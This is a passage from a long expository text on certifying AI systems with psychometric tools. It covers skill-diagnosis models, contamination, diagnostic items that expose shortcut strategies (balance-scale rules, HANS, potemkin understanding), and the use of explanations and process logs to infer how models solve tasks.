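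Survey statisticians have a formula for the damage. If *n* test-takers come in families of size *m*, and the answers of two relatives to the same item have a correlation of *r*, the sample is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent test-takers when it comes to estimating how hard the item is. With 2,800 language models in families of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 2,800 / 50.5, or about 55. These numbers are invented, but they show how a study of thousands could have the precision of a study of dozens. The problem also makes the revised Q-matrix of Liu and colleagues less trustworthy, because a quirk that one popular base model passed on to hundreds of descendants would count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence.

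The violation would show up in the data as related language models sharing far more mistakes than unrelated ones with the same profile. Relations between skills would also differ between model families. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills in which language models with the rarer skill nearly always had the more common one too. They repeated the search within five families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When they compared any two families, only 9 to 31 percent of the pairs found in either family were found in both.

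A certifier can refit the skill model without any models related to the system being certified and check whether the system's profile stays about the same. Error estimates should come from leaving out whole model families at a time. SkillEval's test on 200 new language models is weaker than it looks, because they came from the same collection as the 3,048 used for training and many probably had close relatives there.

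The choice of test-takers can also produce odd results. In Liu and colleagues' data, language models built on Llama 2 solved an average of 28.5 percent of the problems, while those built on its successor, Llama 3, solved only 12.1 percent. The study had dropped every model that scored below 5 percent, so perhaps only unusually strong descendants of Llama 2 remained. Errors in the records of which model descends from which could have the same effect.

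Often the certifier has the opposite problem, with only one system and no population. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a DINA diagnosis of one language model in which every slip and guessing rate was set to 10 percent. With those rates, a wrong answer divides the odds of mastery by 9. With rates like those Liu and colleagues estimated, about 50 percent for slips and 15 percent for guesses, it would divide them by only 1.7. Rates estimated from pupils can't be used instead, because *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that language models do not respond to test items as people do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) has a language model simulate many test-takers with assigned skills, but their abilities still depend on that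 model. A certifier with one system should try several plausible rates and distrust any verdict that changes with them.

### Mastery that is partial or unsteady

Liu and colleagues reported slip rates of around one half (their notation leaves it unclear whether the average was 53 or 47 percent). At that rate, a language model with every skill a problem requires would still fail about half the time, which fits poorly with DINA's assumption that skills are all-or-nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates to the difficulty of the problems, but the rates would also be high if the Q-matrix omitted required skills or if skills worked only some of the time.

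A skill model can assign a high probability in such a case even when it doesn't fit the data. Suppose that 40 items require one skill, with a slip rate of 10 percent and a guessing rate of 20 percent. A solver with the skill should get about 36 right, and a solver without it about 8. A language model that gets 22 right matches neither description, but if the starting odds are even, DINA gives a 99 percent probability that the skill is absent. With 24 right answers, it gives a 94 percent probability that the skill is present. The certifier should therefore check the raw success rates for each skill before looking at these probabilities. If many of the rates lie well between the two expected values, the all-or-nothing model is wrong for this system. SkillEval and *Beyond Scores* avoid the problem by grading mastery on a continuous scale.

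Labels of "mastery" also need checking against the models' answers. In the medical study, all 41 language models were classified as having mastered cardiology, including one with only half a billion parameters that was among the lowest scorers. None were classified as having mastered liver disorders, although the best model got 91 percent of the whole test right. Zheng and colleagues classified the models by comparing their answers with patterns estimated partly from the same group, so a model could be labeled as having mastered a subject without a high success rate in it. When every model passes or every model fails a subject, a certifier should suspect the labels or the method before drawing conclusions about what the models know.

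A model may also show mastery of a skill under some conditions but not others. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that language models' sensitivity to wording and settings makes it harder to assume that their traits are stable. In *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, researchers gave eight language models a German medical school admission test several times, and some were much less consistent than others. The usual ways of running a test hide this variation. Zheng and colleagues turned randomness off, so that each question had one repeatable answer, and Kuang and colleagues averaged ten answers to each question. A certifier should ask each item several times, with the wordings and settings that users will have, and report how much the results vary.

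### Items that succeed or fail together

Skill models multiply the evidence from separate items. This is correct only if the items are independent given the skills, meaning that among solvers with the same skills, success on one item does not make success on another more likely. In the earlier example with one skill, four right answers raised the probability of mastery from 50 percent to 99.8 percent. If the four items are copies of one template, and a solver who gets one right always gets the others right, four right answers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability rises only to 82 percent.

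Benchmarks contain many such copies. About 60 percent of SkillEval's items come from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which includes many puzzles of the same form, such as those about a chain of people who each say whether the previous person lies. The way a test is run can also make results on unrelated items correlated. Kuang and colleagues cut off each answer after 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A language model that reasons aloud first could be cut off before it answers, and would then fail questions on leases, tax and auditing for a reason unrelated to finance.

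To find such ties, the certifier can check whether language models succeed on both items in a pair more often than their profiles predict. Items linked in this way probably share a template, a format or a skill missing from the Q-matrix. The certifier can then count each template once and read a sample of the wrong answers for a common cause, such as a sentence that stops halfway.

### Items that the system has seen before

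Unlike most pupils, a language model may have seen the test answers beforehand, because MATH has been online with worked solutions since 2021. Ye and colleagues call the presence of test items in training data *data contamination*, and note that it inflates scores. Like other shortcuts, memorised answers raise the guessing rate if they cover only some of a skill's items, and look like mastery if they cover them all.

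One possible sign is success that does not depend on difficulty. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, found that four of the 15 weakest language models in its sample had success rates that did not fall as the questions got harder. The study does not establish the cause. Memorised answers or blind guessing on multiple-choice questions could produce this pattern. Cui and colleagues compared eight language models with 18,066 students and found that the models often answered a question correctly after failing questions on its prerequisites. They suspect pattern matching, but memorisation would also explain the result, as would wrong labels, since a fifth of the labels they checked were wrong.

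A sharper test compares old items with new ones that have the same row in the Q-matrix and similar difficulty for people. A system that has the skill should do about equally well on both. A certifier testing many language models can also look for *differential item functioning*, where one group does better on an item than another group of equal ability. Here the groups would be language models trained before and after the item's publication, matched on their answers to other items.

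As a simpler precaution, Zheng and colleagues used a test bank that is not public. But they sent the questions to commercial language models through an outside service, so a later certifier could not be sure that the questions were still unseen.

### Where a profile is useful

A certifier can use a profile to choose what to test next, even if the profile is only a more detailed score. SkillEval does this automatically by choosing each question based on the answers so far. It gives priority to questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly, especially those that involve several skills. After 20 questions chosen this way, its predictions of benchmark scores were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, the same as after 100 questions chosen at random.

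The Q-matrix shows which skills a set of items covers. In SkillEval, MATH and IFEval together covered 87 of the 100 skills, and the science benchmark GPQA raised that to 98. The 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard added one more skill. A certifier with a limited budget could instead add items for skills that have few. In the medical study, radiology and neuroscience had three questions each, too few to support a claim about either.

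A finding of low mastery is usually more informative than one of high mastery. Kuang and colleagues' method indicated that Claude 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, had not mastered two accountancy concepts. The model had answered all six questions on those concepts wrongly, and five auditors who labelled the questions independently mostly agreed about what each one tested. A simple count of wrong answers would have revealed the same gap, though counting works less well when each question needs several skills. If a certificate is meant to cover those concepts, six failures out of six are enough to withhold it, whatever strategy produced them.

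A finding of high mastery needs further testing. If Claude 3.5 had answered all six questions correctly, the certifier would still not know whether the model could apply the concepts to an unfamiliar set of accounts or had only learned the usual pattern of such questions.

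## Writing test items that separate sound strategies from shortcuts

Right and wrong answers can show which strategy a solver used only if the test contains *diagnostic items*, on which the candidate strategies give different answers. The best-studied examples come from a balance scale task given to children. The scale is a beam on a central support, with pegs at equal distances along both arms. An experimenter puts identical weights on one peg on each side while a block holds the beam still. The child then predicts which side will drop when the experimenter removes the block, or whether the beam will stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down.

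### Four rules for a balance scale

In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Siegler interviewed children about how they solved such problems, then designed problems that would reveal their methods without an interview. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe the four rules he proposed:

- **Rule I:** compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance.
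- **Rule II:** compare the numbers of weights, and look at distance only if they are equal.
- **Rule III:** consider both weight and distance, and guess if they favour different sides.
- **Rule IV:** compare the torques.

Siegler used six types of problem. In the table, "4 at 2" means four weights on the second peg from the centre.

| Problem type | Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
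|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Weight | 4 at 2 | 2 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Distance | 3 at 4 | 3 at 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Conflict, heavier side drops | 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | right | right | guess | right |
| Conflict, farther side drops | 3 at 2 | 2 at 4 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
| Conflict, beam stays level | 4 at 2 | 2 at 4 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |

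Suppose a test has four problems of each type, 24 in all. A child using Rule II gets 16 right. A child using Rule III gets 12 right and guesses on the other 12. With three possible answers, about four of those guesses will be correct, so this child also gets about 16 right. The two children can be distinguished by their answers to the problems in the fourth row, which Rule II always gets right and Rule III gets right about a third of the time, even though Rule III takes more of the problem into account.

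Later researchers checked the rules with *latent class analysis*, a statistical technique that sorts people into groups by their patterns of answers. Jansen and colleagues report that most groups matched Siegler's rules, but some children used methods he had not listed. One common method among children aged 11 and over was to add weight and distance on each side and compare the sums.

Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, counted how often adding weight and distance gives the right answer. With up to five weights and five pegs on each side, there are 625 possible problems, and weight and distance conflict in 200 of them. Adding solves 148 of those 200 and all 425 of the others, or 92 percent of the total. Researchers often credited a solver with Rule IV for getting 80 percent right, and a solver who only adds can meet that standard.

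One problem that exposes adding has three weights on the second peg on the left and one weight on the fourth peg on the right. Both sums are 5, so adding predicts a level beam, but the torques are 6 and 4, so the left side drops. Adding gives the wrong answer on only 52 of the 625 problems. It solves all three conflict problems in the table above, so a test made of problems like those would not detect this fifth rule, even though it would separate Siegler's four rules perfectly.

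### Right answers from wrong rules

Arithmetic with negative numbers offers many more ways to be right by accident. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980), in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, gave a 64-item test to 127 eighth-graders after three weeks of lessons on it. One student always added the absolute values of the two numbers and gave the result the sign of the number with the larger absolute value. This rule gives the wrong answer for −6 + 4 (−10) but the right one for −14 + −5 (−19). The student also knew how to rewrite a subtraction as an addition, so 9 − (−7) became 9 + 7, which the rule also gets right. On one set of 16 items, the wrong rule produced eight right answers.

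Tatsuoka and colleagues call right answers that come from a wrong rule "false corrects". For some students, discounting them would mean changing as many as 27 of the 64 items from right to wrong. In *Error Analysis*, Birenbaum (1981) compared scores based on the student's rule with ordinary scores. She looked at their reliability and at how many separate abilities the test seemed to measure, and concluded that ordinary scores convey little information by comparison. But rescoring can also hide a real ability. The student who adds sizes can add two negative numbers, and that method is sound for a certificate that covers only those sums.

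To find a student's rule, Tatsuoka and colleagues listed the possible rules and eliminated those that did not fit the answers. One student wrote −5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + −9 = 16. The student had added the absolute values both times, but it was still unclear how they chose the answer's sign.

| Possible rule for the sign | −5 + 6 | 7 + −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the larger number | 11 | −16 |
| Sign of the smaller number | −11 | 16 |
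| Always plus | 11 | 16 |
| Always minus | −11 | −16 |
| Sign of the first number | −11 | 16 |
| Sign of the second number | 11 | −16 |

Each of the two answers fits three rules, but only "always plus" fits both answers. The student's third answer, −3 + −4 = 7, also fits that rule. At most four well-chosen additions can identify any rule on the list if the student uses it consistently. A computer version of the test chose each new problem to eliminate some of the remaining rules. But many students switched rules from one problem to the next, and the program gave them no diagnosis. Subtraction was also harder to cover because it had nearly 300 possible wrong rules.

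Other researchers compiled catalogues of systematic errors in school mathematics. One well-known error is "smaller from larger", in which a pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. *A Cognitively Diagnostic Modeling Approach to Diagnosing Misconceptions and Subskills* (Elbulok, 2021) gives the example of 26 − 17. A pupil who answers 8 has probably miscounted, while one who answers 11 has probably used the faulty method. A tester who records only that each answer was wrong can't tell these errors apart.

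A catalogue of errors may also fit only the people it came from. *Mis-generalization* describes a program whose catalogue of algebra errors explained most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds. When Sleeman tried it on 24 pupils aged 14, it failed to explain a high percentage of their errors, and he had to interview them to find out what they were doing. If a catalogue can fail on pupils a year younger, we shouldn't expect one compiled from pupils to cover a neural network's errors.

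### What a diagnostic item is worth

Suppose a certifier considers two possibilities equally likely, that a system uses a sound strategy or that it uses one particular shortcut. On ordinary items, the sound strategy gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent. Four right answers change the odds from 1 to

(0.90 / 0.85)⁴ ≈ 1.26

which is a probability of only 0.56 that the strategy is sound. The certifier then adds two diagnostic items, on which the shortcut succeeds just 10 percent of the time. If the system gets both right, the odds become

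1.26 × (0.90 / 0.10)² ≈ 102

and the probability rises to about 0.99.

Adding ordinary items is a poor substitute for using diagnostic ones. A system with the sound strategy still gets about one in ten ordinary items wrong, and each wrong answer moves the odds back towards the shortcut. On average, the certifier would need about 420 ordinary items to reach 0.99, but only two or three diagnostic ones.

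The certifier can learn more by recording the answer itself. Suppose the shortcut predicts a specific wrong answer, such as 11 for 26 − 17, and produces it 80 percent of the time, while a solver with the sound strategy gives that answer by accident 1 percent of the time. Seeing that answer once multiplies the odds of the shortcut over the sound strategy by 80. If the certifier knew only that the answer was wrong, the factor would be 9.

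Diagnostic items can also show how often a system uses a shortcut, which matters because a network may use several strategies. If the system in the example used the shortcut on a fraction *q* of the items, it would fail diagnostic items at a rate of

0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

A failure rate of 26 percent would then mean that *q* = 0.2, so the system used the shortcut on about one item in five.

All these figures depend on the certifier having listed the right possibilities. Suppose a third possibility, as likely at the start as each of the other two, is that the system uses a different shortcut, which succeeds on 85 percent of ordinary items and 90 percent of diagnostic ones. After the same six right answers, the probability that the strategy is sound is 0.55 instead of 0.99, because the two diagnostic items eliminate the shortcut they were written for but barely help distinguish the sound strategy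 from the other shortcut.

### Three designs for AI systems

The most direct design is an item on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presented an early example, a test called HANS. Language models of the time did well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but a model could often succeed by answering yes whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. HANS contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow. The models did much worse than chance on most kinds of these pairs.

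In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, varying only random details such as the order of the examples. On ordinary items, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On HANS items that swapped the subject and object of a sentence, their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. These scores are dated, since BERT is far weaker than current models, but they give a certifier good reason to repeat the diagnostic items whenever a developer retrains a system, even if its ordinary score stays the same.

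For the chest X-ray reader, the diagnostic items are images with another hospital's marker pasted on. If the certifier tries 600 of them and no answer changes, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that pasting on the marker changes fewer than 1 in 200 answers, the limit set in the claim.

Another design removes information that the intended strategy needs. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave students reading questions from the American college admission test without the passages. The students scored well above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Medical tests for AI systems have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) reports that leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly after the researchers removed the images.

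Such results show that solvers can pass a test without the intended strategy, but not that they ignore the passage or the image when it is there. A sharp drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a reader that depends on the hospital's marker needs the image as much as one that depends on the lungs. The certifier therefore has to remove the parts separately:

| Image given to the reader | If it relies on the lungs | If it relies on the marker |
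|---|---|---|
| Complete | does well | does well |
| Lungs covered, marker visible | close to guessing | does well |
| Marker covered, lungs visible | does well | close to guessing |

A reader might also fail on an edited image because it has never seen one with a black rectangle on it. To check for this, the certifier can cover an irrelevant area of the same size and see whether accuracy still drops.

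The last design presents many variants of one task. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and sometimes added an irrelevant remark. One problem was to find how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, with the added remark that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five. Irrelevant remarks reduced the performance of the tested models, all now old, by up to 65 percent.

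Variants are useful when the certifier suspects memorised answers or a fixed routine but can't say which. The ConceptARC puzzles, for example, come in groups of ten for each concept. If the certifier required success on all ten, a shortcut that works on only half of such variants would pass about one time in a thousand, but a solver with a sound strategy and a 10 percent slip rate would fail about two times in three. The pass mark should therefore allow for slips, and the certifier should check whether the failures have something in common.

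### When the list of errors comes from people

Exams for people work fairly well even though examiners rarely test for every rival strategy. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains this by noting that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways, out of countless possible ones. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

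They state the idea formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept is a function that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* with this property:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

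A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*ₕ, so a language model might answer every question in *S* correctly and still interpret the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of understanding in models only if any misunderstandings the models have are ones people could have too.

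Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Failure rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 |
| Producing an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 |
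| Editing a text so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rate in the first figure so that 1 would equal chance, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. The models actually got just over a quarter of these questions wrong. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

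One objection is that a single definition is too little to count as a keystone, even for people, since a teacher would also want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger keystones that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. This is weaker evidence than giving the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Many students can recite definitions they cannot apply, and someone who knows what a Shakespearean sonnet is may still write a bad one. Some of the correct answers are also matters of judgement, such as whether a post on an internet forum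 shows a particular bias. So the study does not establish that people don't share the models' misunderstandings, but it does show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. That is enough reason for a certifier to test the use directly.

The failure rates are out of date. The newest of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and current models are much more capable. R1 was the only one designed to reason at length before answering, and it did no better overall than the rest, with failure rates of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52. Results from one early reasoning model are weak evidence about later ones, so a certifier would have to repeat the tests on the system being certified.

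### Rules that no child uses

The balance scale allows a more direct comparison of human and machine errors, because researchers have trained small neural networks on it for decades. When researchers first scored the networks by Siegler's method, they seemed to progress from one of his rules to the next, as children do. But Jansen and colleagues recount that latent class analysis of one well-known network, built by James McClelland, found no distinct rules in its answers.

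Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, applied the method to networks that add new units as they learn. These networks acquired some of the rules people use, including Rules I and II and adding. They also acquired rules nobody had seen before, and the evidence strongly suggested that they had not mastered torque. A tester who matched every solver to the nearest of Siegler's four rules would have missed both findings.

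Shultz and Takane (2007), in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, disputed the new rules. They argued that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable groups, in studies of people as well as networks, and that researchers should disregard such groups. The objection is reasonable, but a certifier can test a questionable group instead of ignoring it. If the group reflects a real rule, the rule should predict its members' answers to new problems, including their specific mistakes.

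The dispute over torque had a clearer outcome. Dandurand and Shultz built a system that passed through all four of the children's stages and ended up solving problems that adding cannot solve. They made a formula for comparing torques available to the network, much as a science teacher would explain it to a class, and added 25 problems that require torque to the training examples. Shultz and colleagues also found that networks could learn torque without the formula, after long training with enough such problems. The earlier failures therefore did not reflect a fixed limit of neural networks. When adding solves nearly all the training problems, training does little to make a network learn anything else, so a certifier who knows the training data has a good idea of which shortcuts to suspect.

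### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has listed

It is easiest to search for shortcuts before the system sees the test. The certifier writes down as many simple rules as possible and runs each one on the items, as Dandurand and Shultz did with an addition rule. For a multiple-choice test, the rules might include choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. If a rule passes, the test needs items on which that rule fails, whether or not the system uses it. The certifier can also train a small program only on incidental features, such as the borders of X-ray images. If the program does well, those features contain a shortcut, even if nobody can yet describe it.

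After the test, the pattern of answers may reveal a rule that was not on the list. Most solvers get easy items right and hard ones wrong, so a solver who does the reverse deserves attention. In *Detection of Aberrant Response Patterns and their Effect on Dimensionality*, Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka (1982) developed two measures that don't require a list of wrong rules. One measures how closely a person's answers follow an expected order of difficulty, and the other measures how consistent the pattern is across several parallel sets of items. In *Indices for detecting unusual patterns*, Tatsuoka and Linn (1983) found that two related measures, which also don't require a list, were very effective at identifying people who consistently used a wrong rule with negative numbers.

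Checking whether a system repeats its failures works best alongside checking whether other systems fail the same items. Suppose a system fails five of 20 item types, and fails the same five on a parallel test. If its failures were random, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 15,504. But the match would be unremarkable if those five types were the hardest, which they might be. If other systems find them easy, the certifier should look for a rule that explains the failures. Comparing with other systems fails when most of them share the shortcut, because the pattern then looks normal. Results from people known to use a sound strategy can provide a better order of difficulty.

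Contradictions in a system's own answers are another clue. Mancoridis and colleagues took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write and answer five related questions on each concept. In a separate request, the same model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They also had it write slightly wrong answers on purpose, in case it marked everything correct. Averaged over nine models, the marks differed from the expected ones about 31 percent of the time, a failure rate of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is chance.

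Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on potemkin understanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. That seems too strong, because the procedure counts a careless marking error as a misunderstanding, and does the same with an intentionally wrong answer that happens to be right. The contradictions are better used to decide where to look for misunderstandings. The procedure also misses any error that a system makes consistently, just as Benny would have marked .3 + .4 = .07 as correct every time.

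A search that finds nothing is only as convincing as the search was thorough, and the certifier can measure that. A colleague trains several copies of a similar system, plants a different shortcut in each, and keeps the details secret while the certifier looks for them. Suppose the certifier finds 80 percent of the planted shortcuts, and had put the chance of an unlisted shortcut in the real system at 30 percent. If the search finds nothing there, that chance falls to

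(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.08

The true figure is probably higher, because a colleague can plant only the kinds of shortcut that people have already thought of.

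## Judging strategies from explanations, written work and logs

Erlwanger found Benny's wrong rules by asking him how he got his answers, without needing a list of wrong rules to check against. A certifier can ask an AI system the same question, and can also read its written working and the log of its actions, such as opening a file or running a program. Any of these can reveal a strategy that nobody thought to write a test item for. But an explanation may be false, the system may write its working after settling on the answer, and a log records what the system did but not why.

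### Asking pupils to think aloud

In a *concurrent* think-aloud, a pupil says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem, and the interviewer mostly just reminds the pupil to keep talking. In a *retrospective* think-aloud, the pupil solves the problem first and describes the method afterwards. Suppose a pupil starts 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by converting to improper fractions, gives up and borrows instead. The pupil will probably mention the false start in a concurrent think-aloud, but may mention only the borrowing in a retrospective one. But talking while solving takes effort and can disrupt the work, and some steps happen too fast to put into words.

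Researchers have rarely measured how accurate these reports are. One experiment that varied both the interviewer and the items suggests that pupils report less accurately when they believe the interviewer is an expert in the subject, perhaps because they describe the method they think an expert wants to hear. The reports were also less consistent when the items were very easy or very hard. A pupil may solve an easy item without any steps to report and may have no method for a hard one. Interviewers should therefore choose items of moderate difficulty and avoid looking like examiners.

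Interviews can also show that two groups reach their answers differently. Padilla and Benítez describe a study of a questionnaire on family support. The assumption was that people who live alone and people who live with others answer it through the same mental process. The interviews did not support this, so the same score could mean different things in the two groups.

Pupils sometimes use a strategy before they can report it. In a 1998 study, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child who answers within a few seconds has probably noticed that the fives cancel, because adding and then subtracting takes longer. Most of the children began to answer that fast while still saying they had added and subtracted. They sincerely described their old method, and only their response times showed that they had changed it.

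### Response times and logs

Computer-based tests record response times automatically. If a pupil answers before anyone could have read the question, the answer is probably a guess. Padilla and Benítez describe how the developers of a Massachusetts test for adult learners used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading, making no real effort or running out of time. The developers rejected all three explanations.

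Longer times are harder to interpret, because a slow pupil may be careful or confused. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) cautions that simple indicators from logs may not support clear conclusions about an individual student. Times are even less informative for a language model. Its speed depends on the hardware and on how many people are using it, and a one-word answer usually takes the same amount of computation whether or not it is a guess.

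Logs of actions provide more evidence of strategy. A well-known example is Climate Control, a problem in the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Students had to find out which of three unlabelled sliders on an air conditioner affected temperature and which affected humidity. The reliable method is to move one slider at a time, because a student who moves two at once and sees both temperature and humidity change cannot tell which slider caused which change.

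*Statistical Analysis of Complex Problem-Solving Process Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows part of one student's log from a problem called Climate Control. After 29.5 seconds, the student set the top slider to 2, left the others at 0 and clicked "Apply". The student later connected all three sliders to the right outputs and finished after 61.5 seconds. Of the 16,872 students in the data, 54.5 percent solved the problem. In 2015, Samuel Greiff and colleagues searched such logs for students who varied one thing at a time. According to *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data*, use of this strategy was strongly associated with success on Climate Control and on the whole problem-solving test, both for individual students and for countries.

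*Taking a Closer Look* gives exact counts for a similar problem, in which 1,399 Finnish ninth-graders had to work out how three kinds of training affected a handball team. The researchers credited students with the strategy if they changed each kind of training at least once while holding the other two constant.

| Log shows the strategy | Solved | Did not solve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
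| Yes | 523 | 143 | 79% |
| No | 21 | 712 | 3% |

Of the 544 students who solved the problem, 96 percent had used the strategy, so a right answer was good evidence that a student had used it. The log was more informative about the students who failed. One in six of them had experimented correctly but made a mistake elsewhere, perhaps in reading the results, and a teacher who saw only the scores would have taught them a method they already knew.

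Logs can also show a specific mistake. *Using process features to investigate scientific problem-solving in large-scale assessments* examined science tasks from the main US national assessment in which pupils had to design a fair experiment. More than 70 percent of fourth- and eighth-graders failed to control the variables properly, and the most common error was to change an irrelevant variable along with the one being tested.

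The definition of the strategy matters, however. *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* distinguishes several ways of varying one input at a time. Some students returned each input to neutral before changing the next, and about 80 percent of those in the oldest group solved the problems. Others left the earlier input at its new setting, which worked fairly well on simple problems but less reliably on complex ones. A certifier who gave both methods the same label would be grouping a sound strategy with a possible shortcut.

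PISA gave marks for strategy on some problems, according to *Automatic Scoring of Items in PISA 2012 Problem Solving*. In one, students used a ticket machine to buy the cheapest ticket that met certain conditions. According to Park, Lee and Park (2023) in *Understanding students' problem-solving patterns*, students could meet the conditions with four single tickets for 8 zeds or a day ticket for 9. Students got full credit only if they checked both prices before buying the cheaper option. Those who checked one price and bought that ticket got partial credit. Of 30,452 students, 7,195 (24 percent) got full credit. The rule is fair because students who don't compare prices find the cheaper option only by luck.

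Scoring rules of this kind can also penalise harmless differences. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* (Han, He and von Davier, 2019) describes an international language test in which people from two European countries usually read the passage first, as the designers intended. People from two Asian countries usually read the questions first, then searched the passage for answers. Reading order was not significantly related to performance, so a certifier would have no reason to insist on the intended order.

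### The rules behind right answers

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind on AI systems. It used ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside", "above" and "same". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The study tested three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on all 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts. The models were asked to state the rule as well as produce the answer. They saw the grids either as pictures or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

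The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand:

- A *correct-intended* rule fits the examples and uses the idea the designers had in mind.
- A *correct-unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way.
- An *incorrect* rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant wrote that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The numbers were arbitrary labels for colours, and their order was irrelevant to the puzzle. Gemini's rule fitted every example, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

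The table shows the rules behind correct answers when the models worked from text and could run programs. The human results come from an earlier study in which people saw pictures.

| Solver | Answers right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
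| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns show shares of the right answers. About 27 percent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people, although o3 and the people had similar scores.

The human figure is uncertain, partly because nearly a fifth of the rules that people gave for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the figure from 7 to 9 percent. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, but the true difference between people and o3 could be well below 20 points. The earlier study also collected no rules for wrong answers. People never saw the digits, so it is unclear whether they would have been tempted by the same numerical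 patterns.

The sorting was fairly reliable. Four raters independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of raters agreed on an average of 84.8 percent of the rules. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.70.

### Whether the unintended rules were shortcuts

Incorrect rules explain little of the gap between o3 and people, since they account for 6 percent of o3's right answers and 5 percent of the human right answers that the raters could classify. Most of the gap comes from unintended rules that fit the examples, which Beger and colleagues say they do not regard as wrong. A certifier has to judge whether these rules are sound.

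Readers can use the published percentages to calculate how often each kind of rule led o3 to the right answer. The table leaves out three rules that the raters could not classify.

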